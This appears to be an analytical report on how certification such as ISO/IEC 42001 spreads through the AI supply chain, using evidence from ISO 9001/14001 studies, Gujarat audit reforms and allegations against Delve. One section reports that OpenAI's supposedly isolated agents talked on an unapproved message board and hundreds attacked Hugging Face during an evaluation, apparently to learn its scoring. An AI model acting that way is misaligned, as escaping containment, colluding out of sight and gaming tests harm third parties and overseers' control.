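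Ford could pressure about 5,000 suppliers because it was one of the few companies that bought car parts in such volume. In AI, small firms are mostly buyers rather than suppliers. In surveys cited by Hopkins and colleagues, 35% to 67% of businesses reported using AI in their operations, and most of those that want a capable general-purpose model turn to a handful of developers.

Cen and colleagues measured concentration by counting each firm's links with other firms on their map of the supply chain. They also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration that adds up the squares of firms' shares. Four equal firms would score 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal firms, in this case four.

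| Part of the supply chain | Firms | Share of links held by the top tenth | Equal firms that would give the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links between companies | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

The 1,204 firms with links involving models are thus about as concentrated as a market of 28 equal firms. The search began with the large model providers, which probably makes those companies look more central than they are. However, a link with a hospital's integrator counts as much as one with a bank, and Cen and colleagues expect that revenue figures would show greater concentration.

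They also conclude that concentration is rising. The top tenth's share fell during 2023 and then rose until June 2026, even though the number of firms grew, most sharply from late 2024 into early 2025. But the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration score also rose, which normally indicates less concentration, so the level of concentration is better established than its trend.

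Concentration matters less if customers can leave easily. Suppose the small integrator's three hospitals now want the developer's test results on medical messages, and there is a 30% chance that they will leave without them. The hospitals provide $60,000 of margin a year, so the integrator's expected loss is $18,000 a year. Switching to a developer that shares such results would mean rewriting the assistant's instructions and repeating every test. If that cost $100,000, the integrator would need more than five years to recover it, so it would stay with its current developer. The developer can probably guess this, and if the account is worth $10,000 a year, it will not spend $50,000 on special tests to keep it.

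Leaving may nevertheless be the only complete remedy. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a firm lower in the chain sometimes cannot undo a developer's change by altering its own product. If a new version of the model were worse at recognising urgent messages, the integrator could add a filter or rewrite its instructions, but these fixes might not restore the old performance.

Services such as Bedrock make switching easier, because an integrator can try another developer's model under the same contract. The integrator still has to test the new model, and it becomes more dependent on the host. A host may also influence a developer that the integrator could not, because the host represents thousands of customers.

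These conditions favour requests that a supplier can answer once for all its customers, such as requests for certificates. A developer has much less reason to write a document about chest pain for one hospital. The EU AI Act will give integrators of high-risk systems a legal right to some of that help, but not before December 2027.

### Buyers that can refuse

Large buyers can do better, and the US government has the strongest position. When Microsoft began to offer Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot, it told customers that it was keeping them out of its government clouds because no certification was in place under FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme. Commercial customers could turn Claude on or off with a setting that government customers did not see. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate was no substitute for FedRAMP approval.

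OpenAI lists two products made for the federal market, a version of ChatGPT and a version of its programming interface, as meeting FedRAMP's Low and Moderate levels. Customers reach the programming interface through an address reserved for government use. This is good evidence that a buyer can change what a developer does, since a company with no federal customers would be unlikely to run a separate government version. But this buyer has a huge budget and a rule that its purchasing staff cannot easily ignore. FedRAMP also covers the security of a cloud service, not whether the model gives safe answers.

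Without such a rule, resistance can fade. Microsoft processes Copilot requests to Claude outside the area in which it promises to keep European customers' data, and at first it left the Claude models off by default for customers in the EU and Britain. Microsoft says they are now on by default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for organisations there that opened an account after 25 March 2026, although the requests are still processed outside the promised area. Administrators can turn the models off, but a hospital with a newer account that never checks the setting will send its data to another developer without having decided to.

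The setting lets large customers, such as banks, switch off the models of a developer they distrust and keep the rest of Copilot, which costs far less than changing suppliers. If enough did so, the developer would have a reason to ask what evidence they wanted.

### The host and its customers

A host can demand evidence from the developers whose models it resells and from the customers who rent its computers, some of whom are developers themselves.

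Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out the second idea as a proposal for regulation. Training a highly capable model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and only a few companies rent them out on that scale. Heim and colleagues therefore proposed that governments regulate AI partly through those companies, and gave hosts four roles:

- *securers*, who protect AI systems and the computers they run on;
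- *record keepers*, who collect information about large customers and make it available to governments;
- *verifiers*, who check that customers' activities match what they have reported;
- *enforcers*, who limit or cut off service to a customer that breaks the rules.

A host could do much of this without reading customers' data. It already knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and roughly how heavily. Heim and colleagues argue that this is enough to estimate whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much computing it has used.

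For example, suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total is 10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, the paper's case study, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. This customer would have reached just under a third of that threshold, and the host could see the customer approaching it.

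The proposal concerns government regulation, but a host could apply the same method to certification. It could require any customer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to provide an outside assessment of its safety work before renting more. That would reach developers that integrators cannot influence, because developers need computers to train models.

Such a rule would have several weaknesses. A customer could split its training between hosts so that each saw only part of the total. Google trains its models on its own computers, so it would be enforcing the rule on itself. A host that acted alone would lose business to rivals without the requirement, and Heim and colleagues thought international agreement would be necessary for this reason. The rule would also miss harm from systems that use little computing. The hospital's integrator, for example, would stay far below the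 threshold even if its assistant handled chest pain badly.

AWS and Microsoft currently leave customers to decide whether to certify to ISO/IEC 42001. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* tell customers that using AWS does not make them certified, but that AWS's certificate may make it easier for them to certify. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lets customers use Copilot's certificate in their own assessments if they hire an assessor to examine their own controls. Hosts therefore help certification spread downwards as well, by lowering C, the cost of certifying, for firms that build on their services. An integrator that certified for this reason would do so without pressure from a buyer.

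### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Hosts ask more of the developers whose models they put into their own products. Copilot is a useful example because Microsoft added an outside developer between two audits.

When Copilot got its certificate in March 2025, it relied mainly on OpenAI's models, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*. Microsoft later offered Claude as well. Customers at first had to contract directly with Anthropic by accepting its commercial terms and data agreement. On 7 January 2026 Microsoft replaced this arrangement by making Anthropic a *subprocessor*, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf.

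Anthropic moved from being a tier-one supplier to a tier-two supplier. Customers gained the protection of Microsoft's contract, including its commitment to defend them against some copyright claims, but no longer had a direct contract with Anthropic. A hospital that wants something from Anthropic now has to go through Microsoft, as it has to go through the integrator for its messaging assistant, though Microsoft, unlike the integrator, is large enough to get an answer.

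According to Microsoft's *AI Subprocessors overview*, such a company must go through SSPA, the supplier programme that would also apply to the small integrator. It must meet Microsoft's security, compliance and privacy requirements, accept contract terms that let Microsoft keep its own promises to customers, and use the data only to provide the service. Microsoft checks that it continues to comply, and publishes a list of subprocessors that customers can follow for changes.

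This account does not mention any test of how the model behaves. The supplier programme required somewhat more. The version in force in January 2026 also required publishers of AI systems to attest to Section K and provide outside evidence. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could form part of that evidence, and Anthropic had already held one for a year. One of the world's largest buyers may therefore have obtained a contract, a review and a signed statement from the developer without leading the developer to seek a new AI certificate.

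Microsoft presumably tried Claude before adding it to Excel, and may have tested it thoroughly for its own purposes, but customers see only that Claude is in the product.

The auditor returned in March 2026 and recorded no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement. Microsoft called this a recertification. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls it a surveillance audit, which fits the three-year cycle better, since only a year had passed.

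The audit covered supplier management. The auditor could check that Microsoft had followed its own supplier process when it took on Anthropic, but did not have to test Claude. Since the first audit, Microsoft had also merged some steps in its own reviews and reserved senior attention for higher-impact systems. The clean result implies that the new process met the standard, but a customer cannot tell from it whether the reviews became better or just quicker.

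Copilot requests that use Claude leave Microsoft's cloud for Anthropic's servers at AWS or Google Cloud, mostly in the United States, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). A single request may pass through three companies that all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but those certificates may not cover every service the request uses. Anthropic may run Claude on ordinary rented servers at AWS, which are not among the four services in AWS's 2024 announcement, whereas Google's certificate covers its whole cloud platform. The customer would have to compare the certificates to find any gap, and has a contract with only one of the companies.

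Some Copilot answers also combine models from two developers. The Researcher feature can have one developer's model write a report and the other's check and improve it. If the finished report contains a mistake, each developer could reasonably blame the other, and only Microsoft would have the records to resolve the dispute.

### Models without a contract

Microsoft could question Anthropic because Anthropic wanted to sell to it. Some developers, however, publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run without signing a contract. A downloader who pays nothing gives the developer no margin to lose, so V in the inequality qV > C is zero and demanding a certificate puts no pressure on the developer.

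These models are a sizeable exception. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by their number of supply links, as either supplier or customer. The top 15 included DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, and Together AI, which runs open models for paying customers.

Companies that host open models, such as Together AI, restore part of the chain. Microsoft lists Fireworks AI, which also runs open models, among its examples of AI subprocessors. Microsoft can hold Fireworks to the same contract terms and security reviews that it applies to Anthropic. Fireworks can account for its servers and its handling of customers' data, but not for the data on which someone else trained the model, so certification would cover the host but not the developer.

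A developer of open models can still get certified, as IBM did for its Granite models in under three months and with no nonconformities. IBM sells software and consulting to large companies that ask about certificates, so it could lose business without one even if nobody pays to download Granite. A developer without such customers has much less reason to get certified. IBM's certificate covers IBM's own management. If the hospital's integrator downloaded Granite and trained it further on medical messages, nobody would have certified the result.

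An integrator can test an uncertified open model more freely than one it reaches over the internet, because it has the whole model on its own machines. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, so no developer can suddenly change the assistant. Those advantages might be worth more to the hospital than a developer's certificate, if the integrator has the skill to use them.

### Firms that would be checking themselves

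Certification requirements spread when one company buys from another and insists on evidence. Google trains Gemini, runs it on its own computers and sells it in its own office software, so there are no purchases between these stages at which a buyer could do this. Google's own certificate has to cover what separate companies would otherwise demand of each other. Google's engineers can trace a fault from the office software back to the training data without negotiating with another company, and a single audit could in principle follow the same path. But Google chooses the scope of that audit, and its training laboratory has no outside host to ask difficult questions.

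Other hosts are separate from their developers but have invested in them. Cen and colleagues list Amazon's 2023 agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and an April 2026 news report that Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI. Amazon also sells Anthropic's models and rents it computers. If a host with all three ties stops offering a developer's model, it could lose sales, rental income and some of the value of its investment.

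Suppose the host earns $200 million a year from selling the model and renting out the computers, and owns a stake worth $10 billion. If a public refusal reduced the value of the stake by 5%, the host would lose $500 million, or two and a half years of those earnings. An investor also has reason to want safe models, because an accident would hurt its shares too, and it may hear about problems before other customers do. But it would probably rather raise them privately than withdraw the model, in which case the hospital would not hear about them.

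Developers and hosts have recently become less exclusive. OpenAI now offers its models through Google Cloud as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic sells through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A host that works with several developers can do without one of them, which makes its threat to refuse a model more believable, but a refusal also does less harm to a developer whose customers can get the same model from another host.

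The car industry made more progress when its three largest buyers wrote one quality standard and all required it. If AWS, Microsoft and Google asked for the same evidence before reselling any model, few developers that sell to businesses could ignore them. An agreement among three rivals to turn suppliers away could attract competition authorities' attention. All three also develop models, so they would have to be willing to produce the same evidence about their own.

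## What certification changes inside the certified firm

An agreement among the hosts would probably get more developers certified. Their models would be safer only if certification changed how the developers worked, and a firm can sometimes get a certificate without changing much. The evidence on this is much better for ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 than for any AI standard. Castka and Corbett reviewed that research and give a "heavily qualified" yes on whether the two standards improve performance. They find the evidence stronger for ISO 9001.

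### Survival, sales and injuries

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

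Matching adjusts for differences that researchers can observe, but not for what managers knew about their firms' prospects. An owner who expects to close next year is unlikely to pay for an auditor, so some of the survival gap probably reflects which firms applied for certification.

Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch followed listed American manufacturers from 1987 to 1997 and found that firms' financial results improved after they sought their first ISO 9000 certificate. The size and timing of the improvement depended on which uncertified firms they were compared with.

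These gains need not come from better work. If a carmaker buys only from certified suppliers, a supplier can sell more as soon as it has the certificate, even if its workers do exactly the same job as before. Buyers of safety certificates care more about injuries, which changed only slightly.

### ISO 14001 and air pollution rules

Regulators' records measure conduct better. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American plants that were major sources of air pollution. Of these, 151 had an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. For each plant, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance with clean air rules.

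Before any adjustment, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. (The paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, but uncertified plants made up 96% of it, so one of these figures must be wrong.) After adjusting for which plants chose to certify, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification cut the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 1 to 14 points.

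Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment, which has two steps. The first estimates each plant's chance of certifying from its earlier compliance record, emissions, size, inspections and surroundings. The second estimates how much of the time each plant was out of compliance, correcting for unmeasured traits that might have affected both its decision to certify and its compliance. Taken literally, the result means the certified plants would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without ISO 14001, much more than the other plants were.

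In this sample, plants with middling compliance records were the most likely to certify, though people usually suspect that the best firms certify first. A plant that had been out of compliance about half the time in 1995 and 1996 had an estimated 1.8% chance of certifying, compared with about 1% for plants that had always or never complied. Heavier polluters and plants that inspectors visited often were also more likely to certify. Potoski and Prakash suggest that a plant with a spotless record may gain little from a better reputation, while one with a terrible record may find the work too expensive.

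The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing whether it certifies. Potoski and Prakash defend this by noting that clean air rules mostly govern equipment and record-keeping, not quantities of pollution. But a plant with high emissions presumably has more equipment that can fail and more records to get wrong. They report that their results do not depend on this choice.

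Among plants with perfect earlier records, the estimated improvement was 6.5 points instead of 7.7. The paper presents this as a sign that certification helps poor performers more, but the difference is far too small, given the margin of error, to establish that.

Potoski and Prakash think certification works in two ways. The management system catches violations caused by ignorance of the rules, and the outside audit discourages deliberate neglect. They also note that Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own management-system programme, did not appear to reduce its members' emissions. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they conclude that ISO 14001 members on average pollute less and comply better with the law, though the value of the standard's reputation varies with the policy and economic setting.

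The plants in Potoski and Prakash's sample had received about two inspections each in 1995 and 1996, and could be fined for breaking environmental law. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if that law were weaker. This matters for AI because most AI developers and integrators have no comparable inspector, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems have yet to start.

### Certified on paper

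Averages also hide large differences between certified firms. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared plants by whether they held an ISO 14001 certificate and by how well they had put the standard into practice. Decoupling here means holding a certificate without doing the work behind it. Certified plants as a group did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Only the certified plants that had implemented the standard well performed better.

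This may explain why earlier studies disagreed, since a sample with many careful plants will show a benefit that a sample with few will not. But careful implementation may not have caused the better results, because a well-run plant probably does most things carefully, including implementing ISO 14001.

In a 2006 study of ISO 9000-certified firms in China, Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor found that firms chose how thoroughly to implement the standard based on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them, and the penalties they expected. Customer pressure therefore improves conduct when customers keep checking after seeing the certificate. This is consistent with Homroy and Rauf's finding that suppliers adopted climate policies for their customers without improving their emissions.

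The inequality qV > C described the decision to certify. The decision to do the work properly needs another one. Let E be the extra yearly cost of running the management system in earnest instead of on paper, and d the chance that customers discover the difference and leave. If the firm gets no other benefit from the work, doing it properly pays when:

dV > E

If the small integrator has $60,000 of margin at stake and E is $12,000, it will do the work properly only if d is above 20%. A hospital that refuses to buy from uncertified firms makes q equal to 1, but d can stay close to zero if the hospital files the certificate and never asks another question. Asking every quarter how many urgent messages the assistant had missed, and looking at a few of them, would take a few hours of staff time and raise d considerably.

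### What a management audit examines

Even an integrator or developer that follows ISO/IEC 42001 in earnest has not shown that its model is safe. Castka and Corbett explain that management-system standards are based on the idea that a firm that documents good practices for its main processes, and follows them, should usually produce good output. Errors will still happen, but less often, and the firm will have a procedure for dealing with them. The certificate itself gives no information about the output.

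This reasoning suits the Malaysian gasket maker because engineers know how to make a good gasket and can measure one with a gauge. It suits AI less well because no developer knows a procedure that reliably produces a well-behaved model. Developers instead train a model and then test it to find out what it can do and how it behaves.

Testing for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, takes effort and skill. Evaluators build a simulated network, give the model suitable tools and many attempts, and work hard to get its best performance, because a model that fails with poor instructions may succeed with better ones. To test for misbehaviour, evaluators put the model in situations where cheating would give it an advantage and examine what it does, allowing for the chance that it recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

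An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether the developer has a procedure for evaluating its models, whether staff followed it, and whether somebody with authority reviewed the results. The auditor could confirm all three without testing a model, even if the developer's own tests were weak.

The audit still has some value. A developer with no evaluation procedure should fail it, and a developer that passes has at least assigned someone to make the decision. Naming that person on the form helps investigators after an accident and may make the person more careful.

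### Certified parts in an assembled product

Thorough tests of the developer's model would also be incomplete evidence for the hospital, because the hospital combines the model with many other components. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* gives the invented example of a chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's AI service classifies all this as a mental health crisis, a model writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the employer ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress.

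Each component did roughly what its maker intended, so an auditor who checked the database, the classifier and the model separately might pass all three. The paper's main criticism is that most audits examine either the model alone or the finished application from the outside, and skip the interactions between components.

The hospital's assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the developer has trained the model to recommend urgent care when in doubt, the host filters out replies that might frighten people, and the integrator has told the assistant to keep its answers short. Each choice is defensible, but together they could turn "Chest pain can be serious, so call an ambulance now" into "Please contact the clinic" while all three firms' certificates remain valid.

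Tests of the assembled agent, such as those under AIUC-1, are much more likely to catch this. They would show that the assistant gives a bad answer, but not necessarily which of the three firms has to change something. A model with published weights helps only a little, because the integrator can inspect the model but not the services around it.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI, which advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, had a failure that shows some of these limits. Its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and METR published the findings of an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the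 answers.

It is unclear whether the certificate covered this work, because OpenAI's public description of the scope does not specify whether unreleased models are included. But the scope includes the role of AI producer, and testing is part of developing AI, so an auditor could reasonably have treated the evaluation as in scope. The full scope statement and the statement of applicability might settle this. The public description is also undated, so it does not establish that OpenAI held the certificate in July.

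If OpenAI held the certification at the time, the case shows that a developer can have a certified AI management system and still lose control of its agents during a test, which a buyer might not expect. It doesn't show that certification is useless, because management-system standards are meant to make failures rarer, and a single failure is almost no evidence of how often failures happen. Measuring that would require comparing incidents at certified and uncertified developers, but only a few developers run tests on this scale.

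The case also doesn't show that OpenAI's auditor did a bad job. The agents were supposed to be isolated. If they got out because staff skipped a step in setting up the test, an auditor who happened to sample that test might have noticed. But if staff followed every step and the design was too weak to hold the agents, the paperwork would have looked fine. METR's findings concern what the agents did and why, which a management system audit is not designed to discover.

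The certificate should become more useful after the incident. When something goes wrong, a certified firm has to investigate, correct the cause and check that the correction worked. If the evaluation was in scope, the next surveillance audit ought to establish whether OpenAI did this. Buyers could ask to see the result, although OpenAI would probably consider much of it confidential.

Hugging Face could have done little with the certificate in any case, because it was the target of an attack and had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

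### Strict standards and popular ones

A stricter standard could remedy this by requiring developers to test models for dangerous abilities and to keep agents contained, but stricter standards tend to attract fewer firms. In farm animal welfare, for example, nearly the whole industry has adopted standards that largely describe what most farms already do, while fewer producers take part in the stricter ones run by independent animal-welfare groups.

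Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, found the same pattern in voluntary programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The table compares three of the best known.

| Programme | What a firm had to do to join | What it got | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Send a letter promising to cut releases of at least one of 17 chemicals, by any amount | A certificate of appreciation | About 1,300 |
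| Performance Track | Meet requirements similar to ISO 14001's, and pass the EPA's screening | Low priority for routine inspections, less paperwork | About 550 |
| Project XL | Pass the most demanding entry process of the three | The largest rewards of the three | About 50 |

The 33/50 programme had almost no standards. According to an evaluation that the EPA commissioned, up to 40% of the companies received certificates although the EPA could not quantify their promises. Nobody checked whether they kept those promises. Reported releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995, but the programme does not account for all of that reduction, since 28% of it came before the programme began and about a fifth came from a single chemical that an international treaty banned. Participants cut their releases by 49% between 1991 and 1994 and non-participants by 30%, and part of that gap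 may reflect which companies chose to join.

ISO 14001 had about ten times as many American members as the EPA's Performance Track, although the two had similar requirements and Performance Track offered greater rewards. Coglianese and Nash explain that the EPA takes a political risk when it rewards companies it also regulates, so it screens applicants more strictly as the rewards grow, and the screening deters more firms than the rewards attract.

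A standard's total effect depends on how many firms adopt it and how much each one changes. Suppose 50 firms adopt a strict standard that halves their serious failures, while 1,300 firms adopt a lenient one that cuts theirs by 2%. If the firms are otherwise alike, the strict standard prevents as many failures as 25 firms would normally have, and the lenient one prevents as many as 26 would.

AI firms differ, however. A few developers train the most capable models, so a strict standard that only five of them adopted could do more for safety than a thousand integrators' certificates for following risk-management procedures. But a developer that takes few precautions would have the most work to do to meet the standard, and so the most reason not to adopt it.

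### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private, voluntary standards are the most promising way to govern AI. They do not claim that such standards are ideal but, following the economist Harold Demsetz, argue that critics should compare them with the alternatives that exist, not with a perfect regulator.

Some argue that governments have a poor record of choosing technical standards. In the 1990s the American government promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let law enforcement read encrypted messages. Few people adopted it, a researcher found serious security flaws, and the government gave it up within a few years. Firms can abandon a flawed private standard, but not one that the law requires. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to local networks, for example, but Wi-Fi won because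 it was faster and had a longer range.

Standards organisations also compete. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and several browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. They left to form the World Wide Web Consortium, and the web's standards developed quickly. Mueller and Yoo accept that private standards are not binding and that industry can capture the process. They propose careful design and government support to limit both problems.

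Recent events strengthen the comparison. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules and the US defence department has suspended outside certification, so a hospital that waited for governments to act would have very little to rely on today.

The Wi-Fi example fits safety certificates badly, though. Anyone with a laptop could tell that Wi-Fi was faster, but a hospital cannot tell whether an integrator's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reflects months of honest work or a folder of templates. When buyers can't judge quality, firms are likely to choose the cheapest certificate those buyers will accept. Mueller and Yoo list a possible race to the bottom among the trade-offs of their approach.

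They are more persuasive about standards that hardly exist yet. They want test procedures for particular uses, common formats for disclosing a model's training data, test results and known limits, and a shared method for reporting flaws to everyone in the supply chain. A hospital could use all of these. They note that ISO's AI committee has issued dozens of standards since 2017, but mostly on management, basic concepts and terminology. Their argument therefore supports writing better technical standards more than relying on ISO/IEC 42001.

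### Tightening a certificate later

A weak but widely held certificate might still be a good starting point if the body that sets its requirements could tighten them once firms depended on it. ISO 9001 shows that this is possible. According to Castka and Corbett, ISO has revised the standard several times and added a stricter requirement to demonstrate continuous improvement, and certification kept spreading.

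Other cases suggest that the first version of a standard has a lasting influence. People who revise farm animal welfare standards probably want to keep about the same participation, so they set the new requirements near the old ones. Pressure from activists outside that process seems to have done much to move companies to higher standards over the past decade. Microsoft's AI rules for suppliers became weaker in some respects between 2024 and 2026, even though Microsoft could change them without anyone else's consent.

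With QS 9000, the American carmakers kept ISO 9001 unchanged and added their own requirements. Large buyers of AI could likewise accept ISO/IEC 42001 as a base and also require specific product tests. Suppliers would already have the management system, so meeting the extra requirements would cost less than starting from nothing.

Certificates also expire, so the owner of a standard can tighten requirements for firms that are already certified, which a one-off inspection would not allow. If ISO published a stricter edition of ISO/IEC 42001, holders would eventually have to meet it or lose their certificates, and no buyer would have to renegotiate a contract. But the new edition would raise C for every holder, and the small integrator might let its certificate lapse unless its hospitals noticed and objected.

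## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A stricter edition of ISO/IEC 42001 would change little if auditors went on passing firms that fell short of it, and auditors have a financial reason to be lenient. The integrator picks its certifier, pays the fee and can pick another one next time. Suppose one certifier takes five days over an audit and charges $7,500, while another takes two days, charges $3,000 and has never failed a client. An integrator that only needs a certificate to send to the hospital will prefer the second, and the hospital will receive a certificate that looks much the same as one from the first.

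The hospital could object, but it never meets the auditor and usually wants only the document for its files. If an insurer asks whether the hospital's AI suppliers hold certificates, the hospital says yes, and the insurer doesn't repeat the audit. The hospital and its insurer then both rely on a single two-day visit that neither paid for or saw.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested this arrangement. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm that the factory hires and pays. The rules barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years running and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants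 paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things during 2009 and 2010:

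- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks (a *back-check*).
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

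The researchers also sent people unannounced to repeat the auditors' readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from their boilers, but the repeat readings showed 59% over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit.

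The reform cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Under the reform, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

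The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network that several of the economists belong to. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, and the share of plants within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under one and a half times. The average fall also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

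The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show which one caused the results. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee without doing better work if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own.

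In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state, using software that gives regulators and auditors no say in the matches. Plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL does not specify whether the state also kept the back-checks and bonuses. If it dropped them, the system may have become easier to cheat.

In the pollution audits, a back-checker could measure the same chimney again. That kind of check doesn't carry over easily to AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit ends in a judgement about procedures, so a second auditor's disagreement would prove much less. Tests of a finished product are closer to a chimney reading. If one laboratory reported that the hospital's assistant missed 1% of 500 urgent messages and another reported that it missed 6% of the same messages, chance would not explain the difference.

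Second, the Gujarat regulator could punish plants, whereas a private buyer can only withhold business. A large buyer could still copy much of the reform. Microsoft, for example, lets each AI supplier choose its own assessor, but it could instead assign the assessors and have one in five assessments repeated. A single hospital couldn't afford that, though several hospitals using the same AI assistant might share the cost of one repeat test.

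### The allegations against Delve

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on software audits. The nearest thing to evidence is a dispute over Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023. It sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and similar checks, and it works with the audit firms that sign them. *The Mercor breach exposed Silicon Valley’s fragile AI supply chain*, published by Strike Graph, another compliance vendor, reports that Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers and was valued at $300 million in its July 2025 funding round.

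In late December 2025, somebody emailed several hundred Delve customers claiming that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, replied that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, that the accusations were false and that customers' reports remained valid.

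In March 2026 an anonymous employee of a Delve customer published an analysis of the leaked files. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms only signed them. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the files, 493 contained the same sentence about scanning devices for threats. All 259 type 2 reports, the more demanding kind, had identical test results. Some drafts contained a favourable conclusion before the customer had described its business. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.

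Delve denies this. It says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). In April Kaushik said that DeepDelver was not a whistleblower but a malicious actor who had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen company data and started a smear campaign. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* also quotes Kaushik's apology that "we grew too fast" and the promise of a new network of auditors and free repeat audits. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company.

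The shared sentences are weak evidence, since honest compliance firms also use templates. The identical findings about events are harder to explain. All 259 type 2 reports recorded that the company had no security incidents, significant changes in key staff or customer departures during the audit period. If each company had even a 5% chance of a significant staff change in three months, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about two in a million (0.95^259). But Kaushik described the leaked files as drafts, and an auditor might have corrected placeholder results before signing. The signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether that happened.

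According to DeepDelver, the employer paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a security test, after an opening quote of $15,000 for SOC 2 alone. DeepDelver admits that staff adopted policies they knew to be inaccurate because they had no time to rewrite them. Quite a few large buyers then accepted the result without opening the report. Others asked for the security test and the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it could not answer them honestly. These buyers raised d, the chance of discovery in the earlier inequality dV > E, above zero, but only after the company had its report.

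### Firms that relied on Delve's customers

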